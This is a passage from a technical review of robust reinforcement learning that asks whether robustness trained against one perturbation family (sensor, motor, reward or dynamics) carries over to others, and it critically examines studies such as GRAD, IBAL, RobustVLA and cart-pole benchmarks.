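With equal weights, A has the highest average score (575). B has the highest worst-family score (500), and C scores highest under the mixed attack (400).

The worst-family choice depends heavily on the budgets. If the designer weakens the motor attack until every robot scores at least 700 under it, the choice changes from B to A. The choice also depends on how the designer measures returns. Suppose the attacks stay at their original strength and the best possible scores are 980 under the sensor attack and 520 under the motor attack. B's largest shortfall is then 380 points, under the sensor attack, and A's is 320, under the motor attack. A designer who minimises the largest shortfall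 therefore picks A.

The worst-family objective can also be written as a minimum over the weights $w_j$, with an adversary shifting weight towards the family that gives the lowest return. If the motor attack always gives the lowest return, it ends up with all the weight, and the agent never trains against a faulty sensor.

Under the mixed objective with separate budgets, using a second family doesn't reduce how much the adversary can use the first, so a perfect adversary uses both whenever that helps. A learned adversary may still settle on the family that is easier to exploit, as Erdem and Üre's naive attacker did. If the families share one total budget, even a perfect adversary may use all of it on one family.

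### The cost in image classifiers

Researchers first studied this problem in image classifiers. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in a simple statistical setting a classifier must trade robustness to one type of perturbation against robustness to another. The classifiers they trained against several attacks at once were never as robust to each attack as classifiers trained against that attack alone. On MNIST, a normally easy set of handwritten digits, training against three types of attack, each with a different limit on pixel changes, gave only 50% accuracy under attack.

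Gradient masking caused part of the shortfall. Training distorted the gradients that the attack follows but left the classifier vulnerable. Attacks that blended two perturbation types lowered accuracy further. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) later proved in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* that, in a simple setting, no linear classifier achieves more than trivial robustness against an adversary that combines pixel changes with spatial ones.

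All these perturbations alter the classifier's input, so in reinforcement learning they would belong to the observation family. We can't infer from them how much performance an agent loses when it is also trained to handle a weak motor, but they are a reason to compare every multi-family agent with the matched specialists.

### Populations of adversaries

An agent that always trains against the latest adversary can forget how to beat earlier ones. GRAD, the method of Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, keeps the earlier ones in play:

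1. Keep a population of agents and a population of adversaries, and record the average return for every pairing.
2. Compute an approximate equilibrium, which gives each policy a probability such that neither side gains by changing its own mix.
3. Train a new agent against adversaries drawn from their mix, and add it to the population.
4. Train a new adversary against agents drawn from theirs, and add it too.
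5. Fill in the missing returns and repeat.

The result is a mix of agents. Liang and colleagues prove that the procedure converges when episodes have a fixed length and there are finitely many actions, because each round before convergence must add a new deterministic policy and the number of such policies is finite. That number can be enormous, and the proof does not cover the continuous actions used in their experiments.

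They also introduce temporally coupled attacks. Besides the usual budget $\epsilon$ on each perturbation $p_t$, the adversary faces a limit on how fast the perturbation may change:

$$\|p_t\|\le\epsilon,\qquad \|p_{t+1}-p_t\|\le\bar\epsilon$$

They usually set the per-step limit to $\bar\epsilon=\epsilon/5$. A sensor error with a budget of 0.1 m can then move by only 0.02 m per step, so it needs ten steps to swing from one extreme to the other. Such an error resembles a steady wind more than a random one. The per-step limit has no effect above $\bar\epsilon=2\epsilon$.

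GRAD is a general procedure, but Liang and colleagues used it to train a separate agent for each kind of attack. They ran their experiments on five simulated walking robots and trained every agent against coupled attacks. They then trained new adversaries from scratch against each finished agent and reported the median of ten training runs.

| Test | What GRAD trained against | GRAD's lead over the best rival |
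|---|---|---|
| Observation, coupled | Observations | 45% on average |
| Action, ordinary | Actions | 17% on Humanoid |
| Action, coupled | Actions | 40% on Humanoid |
| Mixed, ordinary | Observations and actions | Over 20% on Humanoid |
| Mixed, coupled | Observations and actions | At least 10% on every robot |

The mixed adversary chooses one direction in which to push the policy, and two other functions convert that direction into an observation error and an action error, so the attack includes both families by design.

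The agent trained against action perturbations also outperformed its rivals when random noise replaced its chosen action with a probability of up to 0.2, a disturbance it had not encountered in training. Liang and colleagues call this "model uncertainty", but the noise changes only the action and leaves the dynamics the same. The result therefore shows transfer to a new kind of action perturbation.

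Only one of their tests involves a family left out of training. They changed the physics of three robots and compared GRAD with RNAC, a method designed for altered dynamics:

| Robot and change | RNAC, better version | GRAD |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, stiff leg joint | 2,359 | 2,692 |
| Walker, stiff foot joint | 4,129 | 4,204 |
| HalfCheetah, restricted back actuator | 1,143 | 1,369 |

GRAD did at least as well as the specialist on all three, which is encouraging. But the comparison doesn't include an undefended agent, so we can't compute the transfer, and Liang and colleagues don't state which adversary they used to train GRAD for this test. On HalfCheetah, both methods lost more than three-quarters of their clean return.

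GRAD's clean returns on these three robots were 3,482, 4,359 and 6,047, comparable to those of the other methods. However, GRAD trained for 10 or 20 million steps, while the ATLA baselines trained for 2 or 10 million, so part of its lead may come from the extra training. Training one agent on a single graphics processor took about 20 hours for the simpler robots and 40 hours for Ant and Humanoid.

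The attacks also fell short of the worst case. Every coupled attack is also allowed as an ordinary attack, so loosening the limit $\bar\epsilon$ cannot make a perfect adversary weaker. Yet loosening it did weaken the learned attack against WocaR-PPO, an earlier defence against perturbed observations. The scores under ordinary attacks are therefore probably higher than the true worst-case scores, both for GRAD and for the other defences.

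### Noise that grows with success

Strong perturbations in several families can stop an agent from learning at all, so some methods start with weak ones. *Robustness to Multi-Modal Environment Uncertainty in MARL using Curriculum Learning* (Agrawal, Aralikatti and colleagues, 2023) defines a worst-case objective over all four families but trains teams with random noise in at most two.

The lookahead curriculum first trains the team without noise until it succeeds. It then raises the noise in one family by a step, trains until the team succeeds again, and tests the team at higher levels, skipping any the team already handles. It does the same for the second family, then alternates between the two until it can't raise the noise in either. It can't skip levels of reward noise, because reward noise can't be tested on a finished policy.

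In the main task, three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. For observation and action noise, the table shows the highest tested level at which the team succeeded at least 90% of the time, with the other noise at zero. For reward noise, it shows the highest level at which training still worked.

| Training | Reward noise | Observation noise | Action noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family, no curriculum | 9 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
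| One family, curriculum | 47 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Reward and observation | 29 | 0.8 | – |
| Reward and action | 50 | – | 2.4 |
| Observation and action | – | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The text of the paper puts the single-family curriculum's action limit at 2.0, but the reported success rates support 2.4.

Training on reward and observation noise together lowered the limit for both. Adding observation noise to training on action noise seems to have helped the team tolerate action noise, since it succeeded 96% of the time at a level of 3.0, compared with 90% at 2.4 for the team trained on action noise alone. This could be transfer, but the reported spreads cover only variation between test episodes, not between training runs. In the two other tasks, training on a second family usually lowered the limits a little.

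A team of agents that can handle each type of noise alone may still fail when the types occur together. With observation noise at 1.0, the success rate was 93% without action noise, 80% with action noise at 1.0, and 26% with action noise at 3.0. Agrawal and colleagues did not combine all three families because doing so made learning difficult and reduced final robustness. All the limits they report are for families the agents had trained on.

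Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobustVLA*, applied a similar schedule to a much larger system. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs commands for a robot arm. RobustVLA continues the training of such a model with reinforcement learning and adds two penalties to the PPO objective:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{PPO}}+\alpha\,\mathbb E\Big[\min\big\{\|\nabla_s\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\|^2,\,G_{\max}\big\}\Big]+\beta\,\mathbb E\Big[\|\mu_\theta(s)-\mu_{\theta^-}(s)\|^2\Big]$$

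The first penalty, which $G_{\max}$ caps, discourages the policy from reacting sharply to its input. The second discourages large changes in the average action $\mu$ between the old weights $\theta^-$ and the new weights $\theta$. One version of the method also raises the noise when the smoothed success rate exceeds 80% and lowers it when the rate drops below 60%.

The theory behind the penalties bounds the gap between the trained policy and an expert by a constant times

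$$H L_r L_f^{H}\Big(\epsilon_{\text{offline}}+\sum_i\delta_i+\lambda\epsilon_s+\sigma\sqrt d\Big)$$

Here $H$ is the episode length, $L_r$ and $L_f$ limit how steeply the reward and the next state can change, and $\epsilon_{\text{offline}}$ is the initial policy's distance from the expert. The observation error $\epsilon_s$ is multiplied by $\lambda$, the policy's sensitivity, which the first penalty reduces. The action noise enters through $\sigma\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of action dimensions, and neither penalty affects this term. The second penalty reduces the total change between updates, $\sum_i\delta_i$, which would be in the bound even without action noise, so the link between this penalty and action noise is indirect. The bound is also very loose. With $L_f=1.1$ and 200 steps, the factor $L_f^H$ alone is about 190 million.

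The tests used simulated household tasks from LIBERO, a standard benchmark. They covered five distortions of the camera image, three levels of action noise, and a joint test of image rotation and mild action noise. The table shows average success rates in per cent. RIPT-VLA applies reinforcement learning to OpenVLA-OFT without the two penalties.

| Model | Observation | Action | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|
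| OpenVLA-OFT | 80.6 | 53.5 | 69.5 |
| RIPT-VLA | 80.8 | 50.5 | 78.2 |
| RobustVLA | 82.5 | 54.8 | 78.7 |
| RobustVLA with noise schedule | 82.2 | 54.7 | 82.1 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered resistance to action noise by 3 points, and RobustVLA more than recovered the loss. In the joint test, most of the improvement over OpenVLA-OFT came from reinforcement learning itself. The penalties alone added half a point, and the noise schedule added 3.4 more. Those 3.4 points came from a single group of tasks, in which success rose from 68.2% to 82.0%. Gains and losses in the other three groups canceled out.

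These are modest improvements in the two families the method was designed for. Zhang and colleagues leave changed dynamics and outside forces to future work. The extra training took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, which is little compute for a model of this size.

### Breaking up a team

A team of agents can fail because its members stop responding to one another, even if each still acts sensibly. Lee and colleagues based their training method, interaction-breaking adversarial learning (IBAL), on this weakness. They also prove that fixed attacks on observations and actions can be incorporated into one ordinary decision problem.

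At the start of each episode, IBAL splits the team at random into a small group and a larger one. It then uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, to choose both attacks:

1. The observation attack finds the parts of each agent's observation that carry the most information about the other group's actions and sets them to zero. The two groups become largely invisible to each other.
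2. The action attack sometimes replaces the small group's actions with those that reveal least about what the other group is doing. In practice, these agents tend to retreat.
3. When the team's success rate reaches 80%, IBAL raises the maximum probability of an action attack by a tenth.

Lee and colleagues tested IBAL on six battles in the video game StarCraft II. The rivals trained on one family include a team trained against FGSM, which takes one step along the gradient to find a harmful observation error, and WALL, which trained against Wolfpack, an attack that disrupts one agent's actions and then those of the teammates that respond. These are win rates in per cent for eight marines against eight:

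| Test | Undefended | FGSM-trained | WALL | IBAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.8 | 98.0 | 96.5 | 99.3 |
| FGSM (observation) | 75.7 | 96.5 | 92.7 | 95.6 |
| Wolfpack (action) | 14.6 | 41.7 | 85.5 | 79.0 |
| Interaction-breaking (both) | 7.3 | 10.4 | 13.5 | 88.4 |
| One marine disabled | 13.3 | 21.9 | 25.4 | 87.0 |
| All marines start with 15% less health | 52.5 | 64.6 | 70.8 | 89.8 |

IBAL nearly matches each specialist against the attack that specialist was trained on. The FGSM-trained team outperformed IBAL under FGSM in five of the six battles, and WALL outperformed it under Wolfpack in four, by at most 13 points. Training against both families therefore sacrificed some robustness to each, but less than in the image classifiers, and it did not lower clean win rates.

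IBAL's average over the six conditions in the main comparison is 10 to 17 points higher than WALL's, but one of those conditions is the attack IBAL trained on. When the attack each method trained on is excluded, the lead shrinks to 3 points or less in five battles and about 9 in the sixth. Against the remaining, more conventional attacks, a team trained only against attacks on actions did almost as well as one trained against both families.

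In the same data, WALL's transfer from actions to observations, relative to the FGSM-trained team, was between 0.74 and 0.98 in five battles and −0.3 in the sixth. Transfer in the other direction, from FGSM training to Wolfpack, ranged from 0.18 to 0.74. This is the reverse of Erdem and Üre's result, in which action training gave little protection against false observations on two of three tasks. The attacks may explain the difference, since FGSM altered only one random agent's observation at each step.

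The last two rows of the table show results for changes that neither attack makes directly. With one unit disabled, IBAL won more often than any rival in all six battles, and led by more than 35 points in three of them. IBAL's training already includes something similar, though, because an agent that can't see a teammate, or whose teammate has been driven away, must manage without it. Reduced health is less similar to the training. With 15% less health, IBAL still had the highest win rate in every battle, but its lead over the best rival was about 3 points or less in all of them except the one in the table.

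Lee and colleagues also trained versions of IBAL with only one of the two attacks. With one marine disabled, both versions won substantially less often than full IBAL. Since the rest of the method was the same, this is good evidence that training against two families can protect a team better than training against one, even when the change belongs to neither family.

Another comparison in the paper replaced the masking with noise or FGSM errors on the same parts of the observation. The win rate fell from 88.4% to 78.1% with noise and 38.5% with FGSM errors. According to the paper, one marine was disabled in this test, but IBAL's 88.4% is the score reported for the interaction-breaking attack. If the scores do come from that attack, they mainly show that training with masking helps an agent withstand masking.

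IBAL added little training time, averaging 55.7 hours compared with 47.3 for the undefended team. WALL took about 100 hours, and ATLA, which uses a learned adversary, took 106.

### A third family

Most of these methods cover only two families, although the tools for testing more already exist. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, has separate controls for errors in observations, actions and rewards, and for changes to gravity, friction and the hands' starting position. A tester can combine these perturbations freely, or train an agent on some and hold out another for testing.

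*AgentRobustBench* (2026) makes a comparison of this second kind. Its agents are small language models that call software tools, trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. One model trained on observation and action perturbations, and another trained on those two plus reward perturbations. Their training sets were the same size, and they trained for the same number of steps. Unlike the reward attacks discussed so far, the benchmark's reward family also includes 696 test cases for finished agents.

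| Training | Accuracy on reward cases | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbations | 18.8% | 63.8% |
| Observation and action | 23.0% | 61.8% |
| Observation, action and reward | 30.3% | 64.8% |

Training on the other two families raised accuracy on reward cases by 4.2 points, a statistically significant gain (95% interval 1.6 to 6.8), so some robustness transferred to the family left out. Including the reward family added another 7.3 points. If the model trained on all three families is treated as the matched agent, transfer is about 0.37. Clean accuracy was no lower with three families than with none, but even the model trained on reward perturbations failed more than two-thirds of the reward cases.

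## Does robustness in one family predict robustness in another?

The experiments described so far changed an agent's training and measured the effect on its robustness to other perturbation families. A designer choosing among finished agents instead needs to know whether one that copes better with sensor noise will also cope better with a weak motor. This depends on how robustness scores correlate across agents, and that correlation can differ from the effect of training.

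Suppose a company has trained a hundred delivery robots, and some never learned to reach the loading bay. Those robots do badly in every test, so scores under sensor noise and motor noise are correlated across the hundred. Training one of the good robots against sensor noise could still make it worse against motor noise, as in the position-holding example. Training might also improve both kinds of robustness even when the scores are uncorrelated. For instance, if all hundred robots fail completely when their sensors are wrong, their scores in that test hardly differ, so they can't correlate with scores in any other test.

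### Thirteen disturbances on eighteen tasks

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested teams of cooperating agents trained with three algorithms. MAPPO and HAPPO extend PPO to several agents, while MADDPG trains deterministic policies and explores by adding noise to their actions. Of the 18 simulated tasks, six involve a pair of robot hands, six involve a swarm of quadrotors, three involve road traffic and three involve the voltage in a power grid.

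They started from default hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as network size) and changed one at a time, which gave 34 versions. They trained each version with five random seeds and ran 27 tests on each trained team: one without disturbance, 13 for robustness and 13 for resilience, which is how well a team recovers after the disturbance stops. Across the 18 tasks, this makes 3,060 trained teams and 82,620 tests, which they report as experiments.

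| Family | Disturbances | Applied to | Types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Gaussian noise, a gradient-based attack, a learned adversary | All agents (budget 0.1) or one agent (budget 0.2) | 6 |
| Action | Random actions, the worst-looking action at each step, a learned adversary | All agents (0.1) or one agent (0.2) | 6 |
| Environment | Altered parameters of the task, worst of 50 episodes | The whole team | 1 |

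The action attacks use the PR-MDP's mixing formula, so the budget is the probability that the attacker takes over. But according to the appendix, the learned attack on a single agent takes over at every step, which is far more severe than taking over at one step in five.

The environment type overlaps with other families. In the voltage tasks, it includes adding a constant offset to the agents' commands and multiplying them by a factor of 0.4 to 1.2, which are closer to action perturbations. In the quadrotor tasks, it includes changes to the collision penalty, which affect the score but not the physics. The score for the environment type is also the worst of 50 episodes, which tends to vary more than an average. This could lower its correlation with another type even if the same teams were robust to both.

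### How low are the correlations?

Li and colleagues combined tasks with different reward scales by subtracting each task's mean reward from its scores and dividing by the task's standard deviation. They then computed the Pearson correlation between every pair of disturbance types. The correlation is 1 if the scores under two disturbances rise together along a straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

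Next, they ran an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups of correlations with the spread within each group. The test statistic was $F(2,153)=9.53$ for robustness and $14.51$ for resilience ($p<0.001$ for both). They conclude that the three families are "uncorrelated" and that robustness to one does not imply robustness to another.

This conclusion is too strong. They describe correlations between families as significantly lower than those within a family, but lower does not mean zero. Their text gives no average for either group. We can, however, work out from the test statistic how much of the variation among the correlations the grouping explains:

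$$\eta^2=\frac{2F}{2F+153}$$

This is 11% for robustness and 16% for resilience. Most of the variation therefore lies inside the groups.

Even a much lower correlation can help a designer choose an agent. If two scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, an agent in the top half on one test is in the top half on the other with probability $\frac12+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$. That is 86% for a correlation of 0.9, 70% for 0.6 and 50% for zero. Even if the correlation fell from 0.9 to 0.6 between families, a designer who knew only an agent's score under sensor noise would still do better than chance at predicting its score under motor noise.

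The test also seems to count each pair twice. Its degrees of freedom imply 156 correlations, which is 13 times 12, but 13 disturbance types form only 78 distinct pairs. If both copies of a pair fall in the same group, counting each pair once reduces $F$ to about 4.7 for robustness, with a $p$-value near 0.01, and to about 7.1 for resilience. Both results remain significant at the usual level. The true uncertainty is larger than these figures suggest, because pairs that share a disturbance type are not independent.

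A second analysis compared disturbing all agents with disturbing one. The differences were smaller, with $F(1,142)=4.36$ for robustness and $7.00$ for resilience, and the grouping explained only 3% and 5% of the variation. Counting each pair once, on the same assumption, would raise the $p$-value for robustness to about 0.15. The single-agent attacks also had twice the budget, so the comparison does not separate the number of agents disturbed from the strength of the disturbance.

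Li and colleagues don't state how they formed the groups. They may have labelled each disturbance type's 12 correlations with the others by that type's family, which would fit both sets of degrees of freedom. The test would then show that some families correlate more strongly than others with everything else, but not that correlations are lower between families than within them.

### Skill and severity

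Two features of the data push the correlations in opposite directions. The first, general skill, raises them. Teams with high clean returns also did well under mild disturbances, but this link weakened almost linearly as the disturbances became more severe ($r=0.85$). For the environment type, the correlation between clean return and robustness was above 0.88. If clean return also had a correlation of 0.7 with the score under sensor noise, and nothing else linked the environment and sensor-noise scores, those two scores would still have a correlation of $0.88\times0.7\approx0.62$. That correlation would reflect how well the teams had learned the task and would not be evidence of a shared defence.

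In 9 of the 18 tasks, hyperparameters affected skill more than the choice of algorithm did. Picking the best settings for each task raised clean return by an average of 53% and robustness by 35%. Part of the robustness gain comes from selecting for robustness directly, since the recommended early stopping keeps the version of a team with the best combined score on clean return, robustness and resilience.

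The second feature is the difference between tasks. Li and colleagues used one mean and one standard deviation per task for all disturbance types. Suppose observation attacks ruin the robot hands' performance and barely affect traffic control, while action attacks do the reverse. The pooled correlation could be close to zero or negative, even if the same teams performed best under both attacks within every task. Computing the correlations separately for each task, and adjusting them for clean return, would address both problems.

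These teams trained without deliberate perturbation, and Li and colleagues fixed the policies before disturbing them. This is the main limitation for the question of transfer, because the correlations describe the robustness that teams happened to acquire from ordinary training. Adversarial training could produce a quite different pattern.

### The algorithms have different weak points

MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO did not differ significantly in robustness when averaged over all disturbances, but MADDPG was more robust to disturbed actions and the other two to disturbed observations. Someone choosing an algorithm by its tolerance of motor faults would therefore tend to pick the wrong one for sensor faults.

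Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's advantage to its exploration noise, which continues throughout training. MAPPO and HAPPO also act randomly at first, but their policies become more deterministic as they converge. For observation noise, they credit the centralised critic of MAPPO and HAPPO, which uses information from the whole team during training. The second explanation is weak because MADDPG also has a centralised critic.

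If exploration noise is the cause, MADDPG has in effect trained on random action perturbations and become robust mainly to that family. The study could have tested this directly, since it varied the noise from 0.001 to 1. But the effect of more noise depended on the task, and the study does not split the results for this setting by family.

The study also cites one case of agents trained against a perturbation. EIR-MAPPO, the method from *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, prepares a team for any member to malfunction or come under an attacker's control and take arbitrary harmful actions. The agents learn to form beliefs about which teammates they can trust. Li and colleagues write that policies trained this way remain vulnerable to disturbed observations.

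This is plausible because an agent judges its teammates by what it observes, so false observations could lead it to distrust a reliable teammate. However, the result is reported in a single sentence without scores, so we can't tell whether transfer was zero, small or moderate.

### Rankings on the cart-pole

Studies of single agents also find that the ranking of algorithms changes with the perturbation family. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) reports on four kinds of agent trained to balance a pole on a cart. Two used the ordinary algorithms PPO and SAC, and two used the robust algorithms RARL and RAP. RARL trained against forces that tap the pole, and RAP trained against a population of adversaries that disturbed the actions.

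The tests used five patterns of disturbance: white noise, a step that stays on, a brief impulse, and repeating sawtooth and triangle waves. This table shows which agents did best. The agents ranked in much the same order under the triangle and sawtooth waves.

| Pattern | Observation | Action | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | PPO, at high noise | RAP | No clear leader |
| Step | PPO | PPO | RARL, by a small margin |
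| Impulse | Little effect on any agent | PPO, SAC and RARL, ahead of RAP | PPO |
| Sawtooth | All fail quickly | PPO | RARL, at low amplitudes |

PPO has no special defence, yet it led or shared the lead in half of these comparisons. Glossop and colleagues conclude that the robust algorithms were not consistently much better than the ordinary ones. RAP did best under white noise on the actions and worst under an impulse on them, so rankings can also change within a family.

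All four agents tolerated disturbed actions better than disturbed observations or dynamics. As with other comparisons between families, this depends on the ranges tested.

The supplement reports root-mean-squared errors, where lower is better, for a larger set of agents. WCPG and RAAC estimate the distribution of returns and try to improve its worst part, here the lowest 30%. Domain randomisation trains PPO with a new pole length, pole mass and cart mass in each episode. The table shows results for the widest range of these values.

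| Agent | No disturbance | Observation and action noise | Parameters × 1.5 | Tap force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.18 | 2.53 | 17.27 | 20.58 |
| WCPG | 0.28 | 0.37 | 10.31 | 15.61 |
| RAAC | 6.19 | 5.96 | 4.68 | 8.54 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 1.51 |

The ranking of WCPG and RAAC reverses between families. WCPG's error under noise was a sixteenth of RAAC's, but RAAC did better under both changes to the dynamics. RAAC had not learned the task properly, as its error without disturbance was more than thirty times PPO's. Its lead over WCPG under altered dynamics shows that performance without disturbance does not always determine how agents rank under disturbance.

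Domain randomisation beat ordinary PPO in all three disturbed tests. It trains on changed dynamics, so its lower error under observation and action noise suggests transfer between families. The size of this transfer is uncertain. The ordinary agent's error of 2.53 has a standard deviation of 5.96, which suggests that a few bad failures account for most of the gap. The test also combined the two kinds of noise and included no agent trained directly on them for comparison.

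The results for the adversarial methods are harder to read. These are errors for PPO, for RARL with an adversary strength of 0.5, and for RAP across four adversary strengths:

| Test | PPO | RARL | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.22 | 2.98 | 0.21–0.24 |
| Mild action noise | 0.20 | 2.11 | 0.21–0.48 |
| Stronger action noise | 0.26 | 2.28 | 0.26–1.58 |
| Mild tap force | 20.14 | 8.08 | 16.39–19.75 |
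| Parameters × 1.5 | 17.62 | 5.79 | 16.87–17.56 |

RARL trained on tap forces, and its robustness carried over to altered masses and lengths, which are also changes in dynamics. It did much worse than PPO under action noise, but it was already worse without any disturbance, so the gap reflects poorer control rather than a particular weakness to noise. RAP trained on disturbed actions and still did no better than PPO under action noise. Because RAP showed no clear robustness within the family it trained on, its small gains under altered dynamics don't show whether robustness transfers.

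Glossop and colleagues also trained PPO and RAP agents with white noise. Agents trained without noise did best in almost every test, including tests with the kind of noise the other agents had trained on. Training with observation noise reduced the return to nearly zero. Training with stronger dynamics noise helped slightly at high levels of test noise, but even after longer training, these agents did worse than those trained without noise.

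The ranking also depends on the task. When a quadrotor had to follow a circular path, domain randomisation no longer had a clear advantage, and RAAC overtook WCPG under every disturbance tested.

### Random noise and targeted attacks

*A study of natural robustness of deep reinforcement learning algorithms* (Liu, Lee and Sarkar, 2024) compared five ordinary algorithms on five simulated robots. The study attacked agents trained with PPO, its predecessor TRPO, SAC, and two algorithms that train deterministic policies, DDPG and its successor TD3. Each result is an average over six random seeds, with 100 episodes per seed.

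The simpler attacks add errors to the observations or actions without using knowledge of the agent's network. TD3 and SAC lost the least return in total across both families and all five robots, at every budget. DDPG lost the most, or TRPO if the Ant robot is excluded. These totals suggest that some algorithms are more robust in general, though a total can hide a weakness in one family.

The ranking changed when the attacks used the gradients of the agent's own networks. Under an attack on the actions, SAC did worst, losing a large part of its return even at small budgets, while the other algorithms performed similarly to one another. But SAC did well under two attacks on the observations, where most algorithms again performed similarly and DDPG and TD3 were the most sensitive.

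Liu and colleagues suggest that TD3 and SAC withstood the simpler attacks because both use two value estimates and some randomness in training. SAC has an entropy bonus, and TD3 adds noise to the actions it uses to estimate values. SAC should also have some tolerance of small action errors if the earlier argument about entropy is right. Its failure under the targeted attack suggests that any such tolerance doesn't extend to errors chosen to exploit the policy's weak points. Liu and colleagues leave the cause of the failure open.

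The overall ranking for the targeted attacks puts TD3 first, even though TD3 was among the most sensitive algorithms under the observation attacks. One unusual robot, Ant, may explain much of this high rank. At small budgets, the action attack apparently raised TD3's average return by almost 100%, but this effect disappeared without Ant.

The size of the budget also changes which family looks more dangerous. With the simpler attacks, observation errors did more damage than action errors at budgets below 50% of the normal values, but their effect levelled off above that. Action errors had little effect at small budgets, but the damage kept growing up to 200%.

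### Separating acquired from accidental robustness

Researchers can use Robust Gymnasium, Gu and colleagues' benchmark, to study both questions, about training and about correlation, on the same tasks. In its post-training tests, disturbances appear only after the agent has finished learning, so the scores measure whatever robustness the agent already has. In its in-training tests, disturbances are also present during learning. The benchmark can disturb observations, actions, rewards and the environment, alone or in combination, at every step or only occasionally.

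Gu and colleagues tested ordinary algorithms such as PPO and SAC, robust ones such as ATLA, and others designed for safety or for teams. They found significant deficiencies in all of them. But they ran each group of algorithms only on its corresponding tasks. Testing every algorithm on every family of perturbations would show directly whether the ranking under one family predicts the ranking under another.

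To cover the reward family, such a comparison would have to disturb rewards during training. Neither Glossop and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues disturbed the rewards that agents learn from, and Li and colleagues changed reward settings only when testing teams that were already trained. We therefore can't tell from their results whether an agent that copes well with bad sensors or motors also learns well from disturbed rewards.

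## Does training on disturbed actions protect against changed dynamics?

Researchers have reported positive transfer from disturbed actions to changed dynamics more often than between any other pair of perturbation types. There is good reason to expect it, because an adversary that disturbs actions can imitate a modest change in mass. Several experiments found a benefit, but most had no matched agent for comparison, so they are better evidence that the transfer is positive than of how large it is.

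### The early experiments

RARL, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains agents against forces on the robot's body. It is often cited on this question because they also tested the agents under changed mass and friction, but success in those tests is transfer within the dynamics family, not from disturbed actions to changed dynamics.

*Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, by Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues from the same year, has a similar limitation. They defined three disturbances: altered physical parameters, displacements of the robot's true state, and errors in its observations. Their attack finds harmful cases by following the gradient of the policy's output towards states or parameters where the agent would issue larger commands, which can make a robot unstable. They trained one set of agents on altered parameters and another on displaced states, and kept the best of 15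 training runs for each type of agent.

Mandlekar and colleagues published results for each set of agents only under the type of disturbance it was trained on, so the results don't show whether training on one type protects against another. They left out the results for observation errors for lack of space. Agents trained on varying parameters coped much better than ordinary agents with new combinations of mass and friction. Random variation worked nearly as well as adversarial variation, and Mandlekar and colleagues write that the benefit of the adversary was unclear.

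Tessler and colleagues tested transfer from actions to dynamics by training agents against an action adversary, then removing the adversary and changing the robot's mass to values not seen in training. The comparison agent used DDPG, the algorithm on which they built their own methods. On Hopper, they trained five agents for each combination of adversary strength $\alpha$ (from 0.01 to 0.2), update schedule and type of exploration noise. PR-MDP agents, whose adversary sometimes replaces the agent's action entirely, did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15. NR-MDP agents, whose adversary perturbs every action, often did well too, but their results followed no clear pattern.

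They then used the chosen settings on other simulated robots, where both methods beat DDPG in most cases. These results are better evidence than those on Hopper, where the test with changed masses had guided the choice of settings. Even on the other robots, some of the advantage reflects general skill, because the agents trained on disturbed actions usually also scored higher with the normal mass and no disturbance.

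One follow-up experiment suggests that the agents did not always need to experience the disturbances. NR-MDP kept most of its advantage when the adversary remained in the training objective but no longer interfered during data collection, so its objective seems to work partly as a regulariser. PR-MDP needed both the objective and the interference.

PR-MDP did clearly worse than DDPG on InvertedPendulum, where the agent balances a pole. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings chosen on Hopper may not suit this task, or that the adversary was strong enough to stop the agent from learning to balance. In another experiment, giving the adversary more updates than the agent also lowered returns, although the agent then had fewer updates.

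The cart-pole tests by Glossop and colleagues allow a rough estimate of transfer, with domain randomisation as the matched agent. When the physical parameters were multiplied by 1.5, the best version of RAP gained only about 4% as much over PPO as domain randomisation did, a transfer of 0.04. This is a poor test of whether training on disturbed actions protects against changed dynamics, because RAP had not become more robust to disturbed actions either.

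### Multiplying a command and adding to it

*Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Venkataraman and Seiler, 2018) gives a cleaner example from control theory, a small linear system whose optimal controller is known. The controller sees only part of the state, through a noisy sensor, and performs very well when the system behaves exactly as expected. But it loses control if the system's response to each command grows by 0.07% or shrinks by 2%. The range of changes a controller can tolerate without losing control is called its stability margin.

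A simple learning algorithm found a controller that cost 8% more to run and had almost the same weakness. It could tolerate an increase of only 1.1% or a decrease of 3.7%. If such a controller were trained in simulation and used on a real robot, the robot could fall over because its motors are slightly stronger than the simulated ones.

Venkataraman and Seiler widened the margin by multiplying the commands during training by a random factor between $1-b$ and $1+b$. They trained 20 times at each of five values of $b$, from 0 to 0.4. As $b$ grew, the average margin widened but performance under normal conditions got worse, so a designer can choose $b$ to balance the two. The same happened with a simplified model of a flexible aircraft.

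Some of this success is nearly automatic, because rescaling a command is almost the same as changing the strength of the motor. However, the margin they measured also covers phase shifts, such as those caused by a short delay. Training on rescaled commands therefore gave some protection against phase shifts too, even though rescaling does not reproduce them.

Stronger random pushes on the system during training instead made the margin smaller. The position-holding robot helps explain why. With a gain of $k$, it stays stable as long as a lighter load makes each command move it less than $2/k$ times as far. Any training that raises $k$ therefore shrinks this margin.

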